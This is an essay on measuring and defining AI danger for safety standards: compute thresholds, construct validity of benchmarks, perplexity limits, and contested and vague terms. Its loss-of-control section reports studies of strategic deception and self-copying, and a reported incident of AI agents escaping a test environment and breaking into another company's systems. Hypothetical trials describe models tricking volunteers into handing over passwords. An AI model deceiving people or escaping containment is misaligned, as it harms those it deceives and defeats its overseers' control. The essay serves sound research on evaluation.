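A training-compute threshold is more predictable for developers than a test for danger. Engineers who disagree about whether persuasion is dangerous will get nearly the same compute total from the same training records. They can also calculate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. The EU AI Act relies on this early calculation when it requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold.

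Even counting computation requires decisions about procedure, much as Bridgman wondered how to board a moving streetcar with a measuring rod. When a developer uses one model to write training text for another, the Commission's 2025 guidelines generally count the computation used to write that text. California's law counts later rounds of training as well as the original one.

The two laws differ in a way that matters for Gillies's objection. California's limit is a stipulation, like the warehouse owner's list of poisons, so it can't give the wrong result for a model. In Europe, a model that exceeds the limit is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its developer can contest this, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the limit. The European count can therefore give the wrong result for a particular model, because the Act uses it as a sign of systemic risk.

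The European limit on training computation probably misses some capable models. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the limit. R1, which DeepSeek built from V3 with a comparatively small amount of further training, performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests in January 2025. These results show how capable a model trained below the limit can be, though they don't show that R1 was dangerous.

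Such cases should become more common as training methods improve. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, an ability that now takes 10²⁶ operations would take 10²⁵ in a little over three years. The limits also exclude computation after training, although some models do much better when given more time to work on a question. And a developer could use 10²⁶ operations to train a model on poor data and end up with one that has few useful or harmful abilities.

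A count of operations is therefore a poor definition of danger, but it can still be a reasonable way to decide whose models to examine. California mainly uses it to decide which developers must publish information and report incidents, with further duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. In Europe, passing the limit leads to risk assessments and other duties, and the Act's timetable gave the Commission power to fine developers of general-purpose models from August 2026.

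The Commission can change the European limit, and California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027, and every year after, whether to update the definition of a frontier model. To do either well, officials will need evidence about what models above and below the limits can do, which counting operations more accurately won't provide.

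## Whether a test measures what its name says

A precise test of what a model can do may still measure the wrong thing. Suppose a company gives its model 500 written questions about sales technique and publishes the result as a "manipulation score". Another laboratory repeats the test and gets the same score. The test is reliable, but the model could know a lot about sales technique and still be bad at changing anyone's mind.

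To make that criticism, we need some idea of what manipulation is, since otherwise we would have nothing to compare the questions with. This is probably the best modern argument for defining the term first. A defender can add that Daniell could check Wedgwood's thermometer against what people already knew about fires and molten silver, while nobody has comparably long experience with manipulative chatbots.

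Psychologists have worked on this problem longer than AI researchers have, because they test for attributes, such as anxiety, that nobody can observe directly. They call such an attribute a construct. A test has construct validity to the degree that it supports conclusions about the construct in its name.

### Anxiety and its laws

Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) that a construct gets its meaning from its place in a network of laws, at least some of which connect it with things people can observe. For anxiety, the laws might be that exams increase it, sedatives reduce it, and it makes people's palms sweat. A good anxiety questionnaire should then produce higher scores on the morning of an exam and lower ones after a sedative.

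If the scores don't rise before the exam, the questionnaire may not measure anxiety. But exams may also not make people anxious, or the experiment may have gone wrong, perhaps because the exam was too easy to worry anyone. Psychologists can run more experiments to find out, and may end up correcting either the questionnaire or the law.

On this account, saying what anxiety is means stating the laws in which it occurs. Popper's nominalist physicist could accept that, because the laws describe how anxiety behaves. Cronbach and Meehl also accepted that a new construct would have only a sketchy network of laws, and so a loose meaning. A tester could therefore start with one or two rough laws about manipulation, such as that people resent being manipulated when they find out. Few people resent having heard a good argument, so even this law helps distinguish manipulation from honest persuasion.

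### A bathroom scale that predicts height

*The Concept of Validity* (2004), by Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden, argues that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if and only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores, so fitting into a network isn't enough.

A bathroom scale shows why the cause of a reading matters. Among adults, the reading is a fair guide to height, because tall people tend to weigh more. But a heavy rucksack raises the reading without making the wearer taller, so the scale doesn't measure height.

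One of their own examples is a task in which children look at a balance with weights at various distances from the centre and say which side will go down. Children at an early stage of development count the weights and ignore the distances, so they should answer wrongly whenever the side with fewer weights goes down because its weights are farther out. Here psychologists have a theory of how the attribute being measured, the child's stage of development, produces the answers, and they can check it against each child's mistakes.

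This view requires the attribute to be real, which Cronbach and Meehl did not, but it doesn't require anyone to know the attribute's essence. Mercury thermometers responded to temperature long before anyone could say what temperature was. A tester needs a hypothesis about how the attribute leads to the scores, and she can revise it.

The causal condition is harder to meet for "danger" than for "anxiety". As with smallpox, the danger a model poses depends partly on how well people can defend themselves, and testing the model alone can't show whether hospitals have improved their defences. The test could be a valid measure of a narrower attribute, such as the ability to find flaws in hospital software, and the company would mislead people less by naming the test after that attribute.

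### "Manipulation" at four levels

In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Hanna Wallach and colleagues (2025) distinguish four levels that one word can cover. They adapted the scheme from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier, who faced the same problem with terms like "democracy".

- The background concept is everything people associate with the term. For manipulation, this includes lying, flattery, emotional pressure and perhaps some advertising.
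- The systematised concept is one explicit version of it. A committee could choose "causing a lasting change in someone's belief about a serious matter, by means she would object to if she knew of them".
- The instrument is the procedure for measuring the systematised concept. Suppose 500 volunteers discuss with a model whether to put their savings into one company's shares, and another 500 discuss the weather with it. Everyone rates the investment from 0 to 100 beforehand and again a month later.
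- The measurement is the result. Suppose the ratings rise by 9 points in the first group and by 2 in the second. The model's measured effect is 7 points.

The committee's definition of manipulation depends on whether people would object to how their beliefs were changed, but its trial measures only whether the volunteers' beliefs changed and whether the change lasted. If the model had told them something true about the company's profits, the result might still have been 7 points. The trial should therefore be called a test of lasting persuasion rather than manipulation.

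The committee could fix this by showing the volunteers afterwards which of the model's claims were false and asking whether they object to how the model treated them. The committee has to write down what it means by "manipulation", but nobody has to know the essence of manipulation to find or fix the fault.

The levels also help identify what a dispute is about. The two experts who disagreed about persuasion accepted the measurements but disagreed about what the systematised concept of a dangerous capability should include. A statistician who thinks 500 people are too few to support the result is objecting to the measurement. Recruiting more volunteers would address her objection but would not resolve the experts' disagreement.

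Two companies could choose different systematised concepts of manipulation, build a valid test for each, and both publish a "manipulation score". A regulator would still learn nothing by comparing the scores. She therefore has good reason to insist that both companies use the same definition, even if she chose it partly for convenience.

### How benchmarks define what they measure

AI researchers often don't define the concept a test is meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Andrew Bean and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. About a fifth of the benchmarks had no definition of what they were meant to measure, and nearly half of the definitions given were contested. Only 16 per cent of the benchmark papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty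 to compare models.

A missing definition is a worse fault than a contested one. People dispute the meaning of "reasoning", but if a researcher says which meaning she is using, others can check her test questions against it. If she doesn't, a critic who says the questions don't require reasoning can't tell whether she would disagree.

Safety benchmarks seem to be no better. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* For 79 of these (38 per cent), the makers based their definitions or stand-in measures on an established framework, regulation or societal standard. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished levels of severity, and the makers gave a principled reason for the levels in just 14 of those.

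The 38 per cent figure measures how often benchmark makers could cite something other than their own judgment if someone challenged their definition. It doesn't measure how many benchmarks are valid. An established framework can be wrong, as the American Psychiatric Association's manual was about homosexuality, and a researcher who consulted no framework could still have written a good test.

Yu and colleagues also found that 79 per cent of the benchmarks relied mainly or only on pass and fail rates. A common example is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. People easily take a high refusal rate to mean that a model is safe, but the number of harmful answers also depends on how often people ask. Yu and colleagues therefore suggest this correction:

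calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × how common such requests are

They applied it to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, using a collection of real conversations to estimate how common each kind of request is. The model refused 97.8 per cent of requests about self-harm, which made up 0.05 per cent of queries, and 84.8 per cent of requests for sexual content, which made up 5.93 per cent. The formula gives

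Self-harm: 0.022 × 0.0005 ≈ 0.00001

Sexual content: 0.152 × 0.0593 ≈ 0.009

(The paper prints 0.0012 for sexual content, apparently an arithmetic error.) The refusal rates look fairly similar, but by this estimate the model would answer about 800 times as many requests for sexual content. Even the corrected figure doesn't measure harm, since one answer about self-harm may do far more damage than many sexual ones.

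### When bigger models do better at everything

One possible remedy is to use several benchmarks instead of one. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, points out that people care whether a model can do mathematics, which many tests measure, rather than how it scores on a particular set of problems. A model may have seen some of the questions during training, or the answer key may contain errors, but Kearns suggests that, by the law of large numbers, the estimate of the model's ability should improve as researchers add tests.

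Averaging several tests corrects for their faults only if those faults are largely independent. If a model has memorised the answers to twenty benchmarks, its average score will be very stable but will overestimate its ability.

Psychologists use factor analysis to look for hidden attributes behind many test scores. If people who do well on one test tend to do well on the others, a single factor may explain most of the pattern. Researchers have applied it to language models and found a dominant factor. Kearns argues that this factor, which might naturally be called general ability, is mostly a proxy for the number of parameters. Larger models do better on nearly every test, so scores on different tests rise together.

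Children's shoe size and vocabulary both increase between the ages of 5 and 15, so factor analysis would find a common factor behind them. Calling that factor "linguistic talent" would be a mistake, because it is mainly age.

Computer scientists, by contrast, predict scores from a model's size, but their method makes little allowance for errors in the tests. Kearns combines the two approaches by assuming that a model's size affects its capabilities, which in turn affect its scores, with some error. This fitted results from a public leaderboard better than ordinary factor analysis did, after adjusting for complexity. It also predicted scores on benchmarks outside the original set better than the method based on size.

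This fits Borsboom's view quite well, because Kearns asks what produces the scores as well as which scores go together. But researchers can't name a capability from statistics alone. They still have to look at the tests that depend most on a factor and judge whether "mathematical reasoning" describes them, which requires some idea of what mathematical reasoning is.

### Rating the evidence for loss of control

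Experiments on more alarming properties can also lack construct validity. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) examines 19 studies of eight properties that might lead people to lose control of an AI system, including strategic deception and the ability to copy itself without help.

The paper defines loss of control as what happens when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer what a system does. It focuses on systems that seek power and leaves out cases in which people gradually hand over decisions to AI, though other researchers count those too. The paper justifies this choice of systematised concept on the grounds that a system that resists correction is harder to recover from, and it doesn't claim to have found what control really is.

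Three of the authors then rated each study's construct validity (whether it measured the property it claimed to measure), content validity (whether it covered the whole property) and external validity (whether its results would hold outside the experiment). Each rating was "reasonable", "caution" or "insufficient", and a majority vote settled disagreements.

A study with any "insufficient" rating counted only as speculative evidence, so an otherwise excellent study of deception would count as speculative if its setting was too artificial. A study rated mostly "caution" made the property weakly plausible or weakly implausible, depending on what it found, and one rated mostly "reasonable" made it highly plausible or highly implausible.

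Overall, loss of control was judged "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence and does not mean that the probability is low. Strategic deception had the broadest support, with seven assessments. Self-copying had only two studies, with conflicting results. None of the 19 studies had high external validity, and Uuk and colleagues suspect that responsible researchers may never achieve it for the most dangerous properties. For example, nobody should release a model to see whether it can spread across the internet.

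Situational awareness, roughly a model's knowledge of what it is and what is happening to it, is the clearest example of the construct problem. A model that correctly names the company that trained it may understand its situation, or it may be repeating a sentence from its training data. The two studies that reported situational awareness didn't establish which. Uuk and colleagues rated the property weakly implausible, but stricter scoring would have changed the rating to highly implausible, and more generous scoring could have changed it to weakly plausible. A standard should not depend heavily on the label when the same studies can be read in three ways.

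The studies also covered models only up to mid-2025. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 agents took part, according to an investigation by METR. The break-in has the external validity that the experiments lacked, because the computers were real, but it doesn't show which of the eight properties the agents had.

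### The perplexity of a model

Four months after the breach, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) for a shared measure of progress that doesn't test any particular ability. He proposed that AI companies agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor their models.

Perplexity is a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model reads part of a passage and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. If it gives the actual next tokens probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, then

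perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/pₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose a passage has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Its perplexity is

(2 × 4 × 8)^(1/3) = 64^(1/3) = 4

The model did as well as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A perfect predictor would give every token a probability of 1 and have a perplexity of 1.

Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss. OpenAI published its figures for the models it has trained since GPT-3.5, using a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the abilities that Pachocki associates with several levels. The third column below assumes natural logarithms, the usual choice.

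| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | about 0.76 | 2.1 | Answers to long-standing mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown |

Pachocki expects new abilities to appear in the last range, but he doesn't know what they will be and thinks OpenAI may not be testing for them, which is part of the case for his proposal. Yu and colleagues found that 170 of their 210 benchmarks covered only already identified risks, and only two tested for entirely unforeseen ones. Perplexity could indicate that a model is likely to have new abilities before anyone has thought of a test for them.

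Perplexity also has an advantage over counting the operations used in training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a member of METR who argued that much of the recent acceleration comes from using computation more efficiently. A limit on operations misses those gains, but perplexity falls when a model predicts better, even if training used the same number of operations.

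### What Pachocki concedes

Mint's *Explained* quotes four difficulties that Pachocki acknowledges. One is that companies use different data. Code is more predictable than poetry, so a model with a perplexity of 2 on one company's code could be a worse predictor than one with a perplexity of 10 on another company's poems.

Even on the same text, the result depends on how each company divides it into tokens. The passage above had three tokens and a total probability of 1/64. Suppose another model gives the whole passage the same probability but divides it into six shorter tokens. Its perplexity is

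64^(1/6) = 2

If two models predict a passage equally well but the second splits it into twice as many tokens, the second has half the loss per token and looks twice as good. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would fix this, but companies would still need to agree on the text and keep it secret, because a model that had memorised it would get an excellent score.

Another difficulty is that perplexity doesn't directly correspond to any task people care about. Pachocki answers that improvements in perplexity lead to new abilities.

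He also concedes that perplexity doesn't reflect gains after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Companies then reward models for good answers and let them reason at length before replying, which makes them much more capable without lowering their perplexity. On Mowshowitz's reading of OpenAI's graph, GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which was nearly three years older. He concludes that almost all of OpenAI's progress between the two models came from later training and longer reasoning.

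Finally, nobody knows the lowest possible score. Text is partly unpredictable, so even an ideal model would have some loss. If the floor for log-perplexity is 0.6, a fall from 0.99 to 0.91 removes about a fifth of the avoidable loss (0.08 / 0.39). An equal fall from 0.70 to 0.62 removes 80 per cent of what is left (0.08 / 0.10). Pachocki expects small improvements near the floor to correspond to larger leaps in intelligence, so companies can't treat equal steps in the score as equal steps in ability.

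### Stopping the needle on a barometer

OpenAI has called perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ", to be used alongside other evaluations. On Borsboom's view, perplexity is a valid test of intelligence only if differences in intelligence cause differences in perplexity. But it is at least as plausible that better training causes both lower perplexity and new abilities.

Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, objects to the comparison with IQ more generally. He cites the psychologist Edwin Boring, who wrote in 1923 that intelligence, as something measurable, must at first be defined as "the capacity to do well in an intelligence test". Brock argues that nobody has shown that intelligence comes in quantities, though he doesn't offer his own definition of it.

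OpenAI could answer by dropping the word "intelligence". A rule that companies must stop at a log-perplexity of 0.75 on a certain text doesn't use the word and would be just as easy to apply, which is Popper's point about abbreviations. But the companies would want to know why they should stop there, and the only good answer would connect perplexity with something people have reason to fear. The validity question would then be whether perplexity predicts that thing.

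A standard doesn't always need a measurement in Borsboom's sense. A sailor can use a falling barometer as a warning of a storm, although the barometer measures air pressure. Its usefulness as a warning depends on how reliably storms follow a fall in pressure. OpenAI's figures give some support for a similar link between scores and abilities, but the company matched the two after seeing both. In a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about AI, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI had only a small amount of held-out data. A better test would be to name an ability in advance, predict the range of scores in which it will appear, and check whether it does.

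A limit on perplexity also gives companies a reason to break the link between perplexity and ability. A company that may not lower its model's perplexity can still improve the model by spending more on later training. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much difference this might make, using reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. He measured their abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose about half as fast as they did for the best open models overall (52 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 35 to 75 per cent).

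If the result also holds for the leading closed models, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it holds, especially if a limit pushed companies to concentrate on later training, in which case the limit might slow them even less.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), replied by publishing his own company's curve. He agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, partly because it helps to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but thought it had drawbacks as the basis for a limit, and that a complete set of rules would need to make up for them. These views are consistent because using loss to forecast a model's strength, unlike using it to set a limit, gives no one a reason to get round the measure.

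In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) discuss a different approach, limiting the computation that companies spend on improving their models' abilities. This requires a definition of which work counts. Before giving one, they state what it should achieve. Limiting the work it covers should slow progress substantially, even if companies relabel what they do, and experts should mostly agree on how to apply it. They don't claim that the definition will always identify the work that improves capabilities, and they would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress.

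This is an explication in Carnap's sense, and it shows that a limit needs more than a valid measure. Westover and Sheffield point out that counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would meet all their requirements. They prefer a narrower definition partly so that companies can use their remaining computation to make models safer.

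## Drawing a line through a contested and vague term

A term in a safety standard is contested if the members of the committee writing it disagree about what matters, as the two experts do about persuasion. It is vague if they agree about what matters but still don't know where to draw the line. For example, they may agree that an accident that kills 50 people is a catastrophe but not know whether one that kills 49 is.

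"Tall" is vague but hardly contested. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* points out, there is no absolute answer to whether a man of 180 centimetres is tall, but there are no rival schools of thought about it. "Safe" is both vague and contested, and solving one of these problems may not help with the other.

### Champions without a scoreboard

Gallie's *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) compares two disputes about a picture. If one person says the artist used oils and another says tempera, they agree about what the words mean and can settle the question by examining the paint. But they could agree about every brushstroke and still disagree about whether the picture is a work of art.

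Gallie explains the second kind of dispute with an imaginary championship in a game like skittles, with no points or judges. The title belongs to whichever team plays the game best. One team relies on speed, another on direction and another on spin. Each team's supporters call it the true champions, even when they admit that another team has the largest and loudest following. A scoring system would not settle the dispute, because the supporters would first have to agree on how much speed should count relative to direction.

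He lists seven conditions for an essentially contested concept:

1. The term credits someone or something with a valued achievement.
2. The achievement has several parts.
3. People can rank the parts differently without contradicting themselves.
4. The achievement may change with circumstances in ways nobody can predict.
5. Each side knows that others contest its use of the term, and defends its own use against theirs.
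6. All sides trace their use back to an exemplar, an original example whose authority they accept.
7. Their rivalry plausibly helps to keep up or improve what the exemplar achieved.

Gallie's first five conditions define an essentially contested concept. He added the last two to distinguish it from a merely confused one, where people use one word for two different things and would stop arguing if they noticed.

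"Dangerous" is a criticism, so "safety" is the natural term to test. It meets the first five conditions well. To call a model safe is to praise it. Its safety has several parts, such as refusing to help criminals, staying under its operators' control and not deceiving its users. One company can rank the first of these highest and another the second without either contradicting itself. Circumstances change what safety requires, since a chatbot that runs programs can delete someone's files and one that only answers questions can't. When a company announces that its model is safe because it refuses questions about weapons, critics reply that safety involves more than that.

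Safety may well fail the last two conditions. It is hard to name an example of safety that everyone in the dispute accepts, since an engineer may think of airliners and a doctor of drug trials. For democracy, though, Gallie accepted a loose tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality as the example, so a loose tradition of preventing accidents might be enough for safety. But someone who worries about manipulative chatbots may not be drawing on that tradition. As for rivalry, companies might try to outdo each other in safety, or each might choose the definition it already meets.

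If "safety" fails these conditions, part of the dispute may be confusion, and the committee could clear it up by using separate words for resistance to misuse and for human control. This would help with testing but less with the decision about release, because the committee would still have to say whether a model that does well on one and badly on the other may go on sale.

Gallie thought that disputes of this kind can be rational even though they never end. A supporter who is wavering between two teams may have good reason to change sides after one superb performance, even if it only impresses more committed supporters. A trial in which a chatbot talked volunteers out of their savings might likewise win over a wavering committee member and give the expert who cares only about deaths something to think about. But the committee has to decide before every member is open to persuasion.

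### From fifty deaths to one

Vagueness produces a puzzle called the sorites, from the Greek word for a heap. In the version that Mahtani (2018), in *Vagueness*, sets out, a million grains of sand make a heap, and "heap" seems to have no sharp boundary, so taking away one grain can't make the difference. It follows that a single grain is a heap. The argument works just as well for disasters:

1. An accident that kills 50 people is a catastrophe.
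2. If an accident that kills n people is a catastrophe, so is one that kills n − 1.

Both premises look plausible, but anyone who applies the second one 49 times will conclude that every fatal accident is a catastrophe, which doesn't look plausible.

Epistemicists hold that the second premise is false. They think the boundary is sharp, so at some number of deaths, one more turns an accident into a catastrophe, but we don't know that number. The handbook chapter *Vagueness* explains that, on this view, vagueness is mainly ignorance of where the boundaries of our words lie.

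Others think there is no boundary to know about. Varzi (2003), in *Vagueness*, gives the example of "bald", where neither our concept of baldness nor the way we use the word fixes an exact number of hairs. Supervaluationists develop this idea by calling a statement true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words precise, and false if it is false on every one. Suppose the acceptable cut-offs for "catastrophe" run from 10 deaths to 40. Then an accident that kills 50 people is a catastrophe, one that kills 5 isn't, and there is no answer for one that kills 25. The second premise is again false, because every acceptable way of making the word precise sets a cut-off, though they don't all set the same one.

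A rule-maker doesn't have to choose between these theories. If the boundary exists but nobody can find it, a rule can't rely on it, so she has to pick a number that people can apply. If there is no boundary, then no number between 10 and 40 is a mistake about what "catastrophe" means. Either way, she can define a catastrophe, for the purposes of this law, as an accident that kills at least 25 people. An epistemicist will think she has almost certainly missed the real boundary, but she wasn't trying to report it. Similarly, a country can set its voting age at 18 without assuming that people's judgment suddenly improves at that age.

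The drafter of a standard can also make less depend on where she draws the line. The encyclopedia entry on "tall" contrasts a fixed threshold with a gradual curve, which treats the threshold as varying around 180 centimetres with a standard deviation of 5. On that curve, a man of 175 centimetres has about a 16 per cent chance of counting as tall, and a man of 185 centimetres about 84 per cent. A standard can approximate the curve in steps by requiring a few safeguards at a low score and more at each higher one. Every step still needs a line, but a model that falls just short of one misses only the safeguards added at that step.

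Stipulating a definition works less well when a term is contested than when it is only vague. Nobody's principles depend on whether the law sets the threshold for catastrophic harm at 25 deaths or 24. But if two experts disagree about whether persuasion is a dangerous capability and the committee simply decrees that it isn't, the expert who loses has no reason to think the decree is right.

### Agreeing on the rule and not the reasons

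People who disagree about principles can still agree about what to do. They can vote for the same law protecting endangered species because they think we have duties to nature, because the loss of a species may upset an ecosystem, or because an obscure plant may contain a useful drug. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the American legal scholar Sunstein (1994) calls this an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people accept a result and some modest reasons for it but leave the deeper theory open. Sunstein (1995) writes in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* that when they get stuck on an abstraction, they move to something more particular.

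His best example is the commission that wrote sentencing guidelines for American federal judges. Some people urged its seven members to rank crimes by how much punishment they deserved, but the members disagreed about the ranking. Others urged them to choose the sentences that would deter crime at a reasonable cost, but there was no evidence connecting small differences in sentences with the amount of crime. So the commission gave up on a general theory of punishment. It started from the average of past sentences and gave specific reasons wherever it departed from them. Stephen Breyer, who served on the commission, later explained that there were "such good arguments all over the place pointing in opposite directions".

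A committee on AI would find it hard to copy the commission's method, because it has no long record of past decisions to average, and the record it does have is mostly of what companies chose to do. But it can look for rules that its members support for different reasons, without giving up their own views of what danger is. Suppose a proposed rule requires safeguards for any model that, in trials, talks at least a tenth of the volunteers into giving up their work passwords. In the trials so far, the models have done this by pretending to be from the IT department. The first expert supports the rule because criminals could use hospital passwords to switch off equipment, and patients would die. The second supports it because the volunteers were tricked, and people who have been tricked aren't in control of what they do.

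Sunstein thinks people can reach such agreements even when they have little time, and can show respect for each other's deepest commitments by not challenging them. The side that loses a decision also loses less, since nobody has declared its whole outlook mistaken. But he warns that everyone might understand and accept a bad rule, such as one that nobody under twenty may work. The commission may also have copied prejudice from past sentences.

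### The honest request

An obvious objection is that the committee has only postponed its disagreement. Suppose a new model, without impersonating anyone, truthfully tells the volunteers that a journalist wants their passwords to expose their employer, and persuades a fifth of them to hand them over. The first expert thinks the rule should apply, because the journalist, or anyone who stole the passwords from him, could do the same damage with them. The second thinks it shouldn't, because the volunteers knew what they were doing. The text covers the case, but the second expert can fairly say that she didn't agree to that.

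Courts often face this problem. A man named Smith offered a gun in exchange for cocaine, and he faced at least thirty years in prison under an American statute that punished using a firearm in connection with a drug sale. The Supreme Court decided that he had used a firearm, because a gun in the hands of drug dealers is dangerous whether they bring it as a weapon or as payment. Justice Scalia argued in dissent that "using a gun" ordinarily means using it as a weapon, and Smith had threatened nobody.

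According to Sunstein, both sides reasoned by analogy. They began with a case that the statute plainly covered and asked whether the new one differed from it in a way that mattered. Their answers needed a reason, but only a fairly modest one, and the judges could argue about it without a theory of punishment. The two experts can do the same. The rule already covers all the models that pretended to be from the computer department, and the experts now disagree about whether it matters that a model tells people the truth about what it wants. That is a much smaller question than what danger is.

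The objection still has some force. Judges have to respect earlier decisions, including ones they dislike, which gives them shared starting points. A company's safety committee usually has no such duty, and could reopen the original rule as soon as a new case made it inconvenient. Sunstein also recommends only a presumption against more ambitious theories, and accepts that some cases can't be decided, or decided well, without one.

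The committee also has to consider how to treat doubtful models until it decides. Sunstein thinks the statute should not have covered Smith, because a court shouldn't extend a harsh criminal penalty to a case that Congress probably never considered and that plausibly differs from those it had in mind. Safety standards may need the opposite default. A mistake in Smith's case could put him in prison for thirty years, whereas a company that installs an unnecessary safeguard wastes some money and can remove it later. The committee could therefore agree in advance to require the safeguard for doubtful models until it decides, though this would be harder to defend if the safeguard meant withholding a useful model.

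### Carnap's four criteria

The committee may still want a sharper term than "manipulation". Carnap called replacing a vague term with a more exact one "explication", and he gave four criteria for judging the replacement. It should be similar enough to the old term that people can use it in most of the same cases. It should be exact, with explicit rules for its use, and fruitful, which for Carnap meant that it helps us state general laws. It should also be simple. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, fruitfulness is a matter of degree, and simplicity comes last, as a way to choose between replacements that do equally well on the other three criteria.

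One of Carnap's examples was replacing "warmer", which people judged by touch, with temperature. The two usually agree, but temperature is far more exact and appears in many laws of physics. Zoologists' term for fish is less similar to the old one because it excludes whales, but this lets zoologists say more that is true of all fish.

Suppose the committee replaces "manipulation" with a deception rate, the percentage of volunteers who give up a password after the model has told them something false. This measure is simple, and it is exact because two laboratories can follow the same script. It is only moderately similar to the ordinary term, since it covers the fake call from the IT department but not flattery, or a chatbot that makes a lonely user feel guilty for logging off. It will be fruitful if models with a high rate also turn out to be good at getting bank details and medical records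 from people, because the committee can then use it to make useful predictions. If it predicts only how many people will give up passwords in the next trial, it is of little use.

The British philosopher P. F. Strawson objected to Carnap's method of explication. People usually put his objection as the claim that explication changes the subject. He thought that an exact concept built for a different purpose does not help someone puzzled by an ordinary one. He compared offering such a concept to giving a physiology textbook to a person who says, with a sigh, that he wishes he understood the human heart.

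Explication can change the subject. Suppose a mother thinks a chatbot is making her son depend on its approval, and she asks the company whether it manipulates him. If the company replies that only 3 per cent of volunteers gave up their passwords, it hasn't answered her question. But a regulator deciding which companies must warn users about fraud wanted to know something close to that deception rate all along, so for her the subject hasn't changed. Whether the objection succeeds therefore depends on who is asking and why. *Explication, Description and Enlightenment* describes explication as undergoing a revival and mentions Patrick Maher, who has defended it against Strawson and used it in the philosophy of science.

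The committee should also accept Strawson's point that we can't tell how far an exact concept helps with a problem stated in ordinary words unless we compare it with a careful description of how people use those words. Carnap himself wanted people to clarify the old term before they replaced it. The committee could do this by publishing, next to the deception rate, a list of things that people call manipulation but the rate leaves out.

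Brun (2015) distinguishes explication, which he thinks serves theoretical purposes, from making a term more exact for purely practical reasons. Many of the numerical thresholds in safety standards were probably set for practical reasons. Nobody expects to discover laws about accidents that kill at least 25 people, but it would be unfair to reject the threshold for that reason. The threshold is good enough if it leads people to take the right precautions.

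### Where to put the line

A practical line can have a practical justification. Suppose a model has a probability p of causing a loss L, and safeguards that would prevent the loss cost C. On average the safeguards save pL, so they are worth having when

pL > C

The probability at which they just break even is therefore

p* = C / L

The American judge Learned Hand made the same comparison in 1947 when deciding whether the owner of a barge that broke loose had been negligent in leaving nobody on board.

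If the safeguards cost $20 million and the loss would be $1 billion, p* is 2 per cent. To turn this into a line on a test, the committee needs to know what probability each score stands for. Suppose it knows the following:

| Score | Probability of the loss | Expected loss if L is $1 billion | Expected loss if L is $2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1% | $10 million | $20 million |
| 70 | 2% | $20 million | $40 million |
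| 80 | 5% | $50 million | $100 million |

If the loss would be $1 billion, the line belongs at a score of 70, where the expected loss equals the cost of the safeguards. If the loss would be $2 billion, p* falls to 1 per cent and the line moves down to 60.

We can calculate this without finding out what "dangerous" means. The committee can also tolerate vagueness near the line, because it doesn't matter very much which side of it a nearby model falls on. If the probability rises evenly between 60 and 70, it is 1.9 per cent at a score of 69, and the expected loss is $19 million. Requiring safeguards at that score would waste $1 million on average, which is small compared with the sums on either side.

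The calculation assumes that the safeguards prevent the whole loss. If they prevented only half of it, p* would double to 4 per cent and the line would move up to about 77, again assuming that the probability rises evenly between the scores in the table. The calculation also treats a 2 per cent chance of losing $1 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $20 million, though a hospital that could survive losing $20 million might not survive losing $1 billion.

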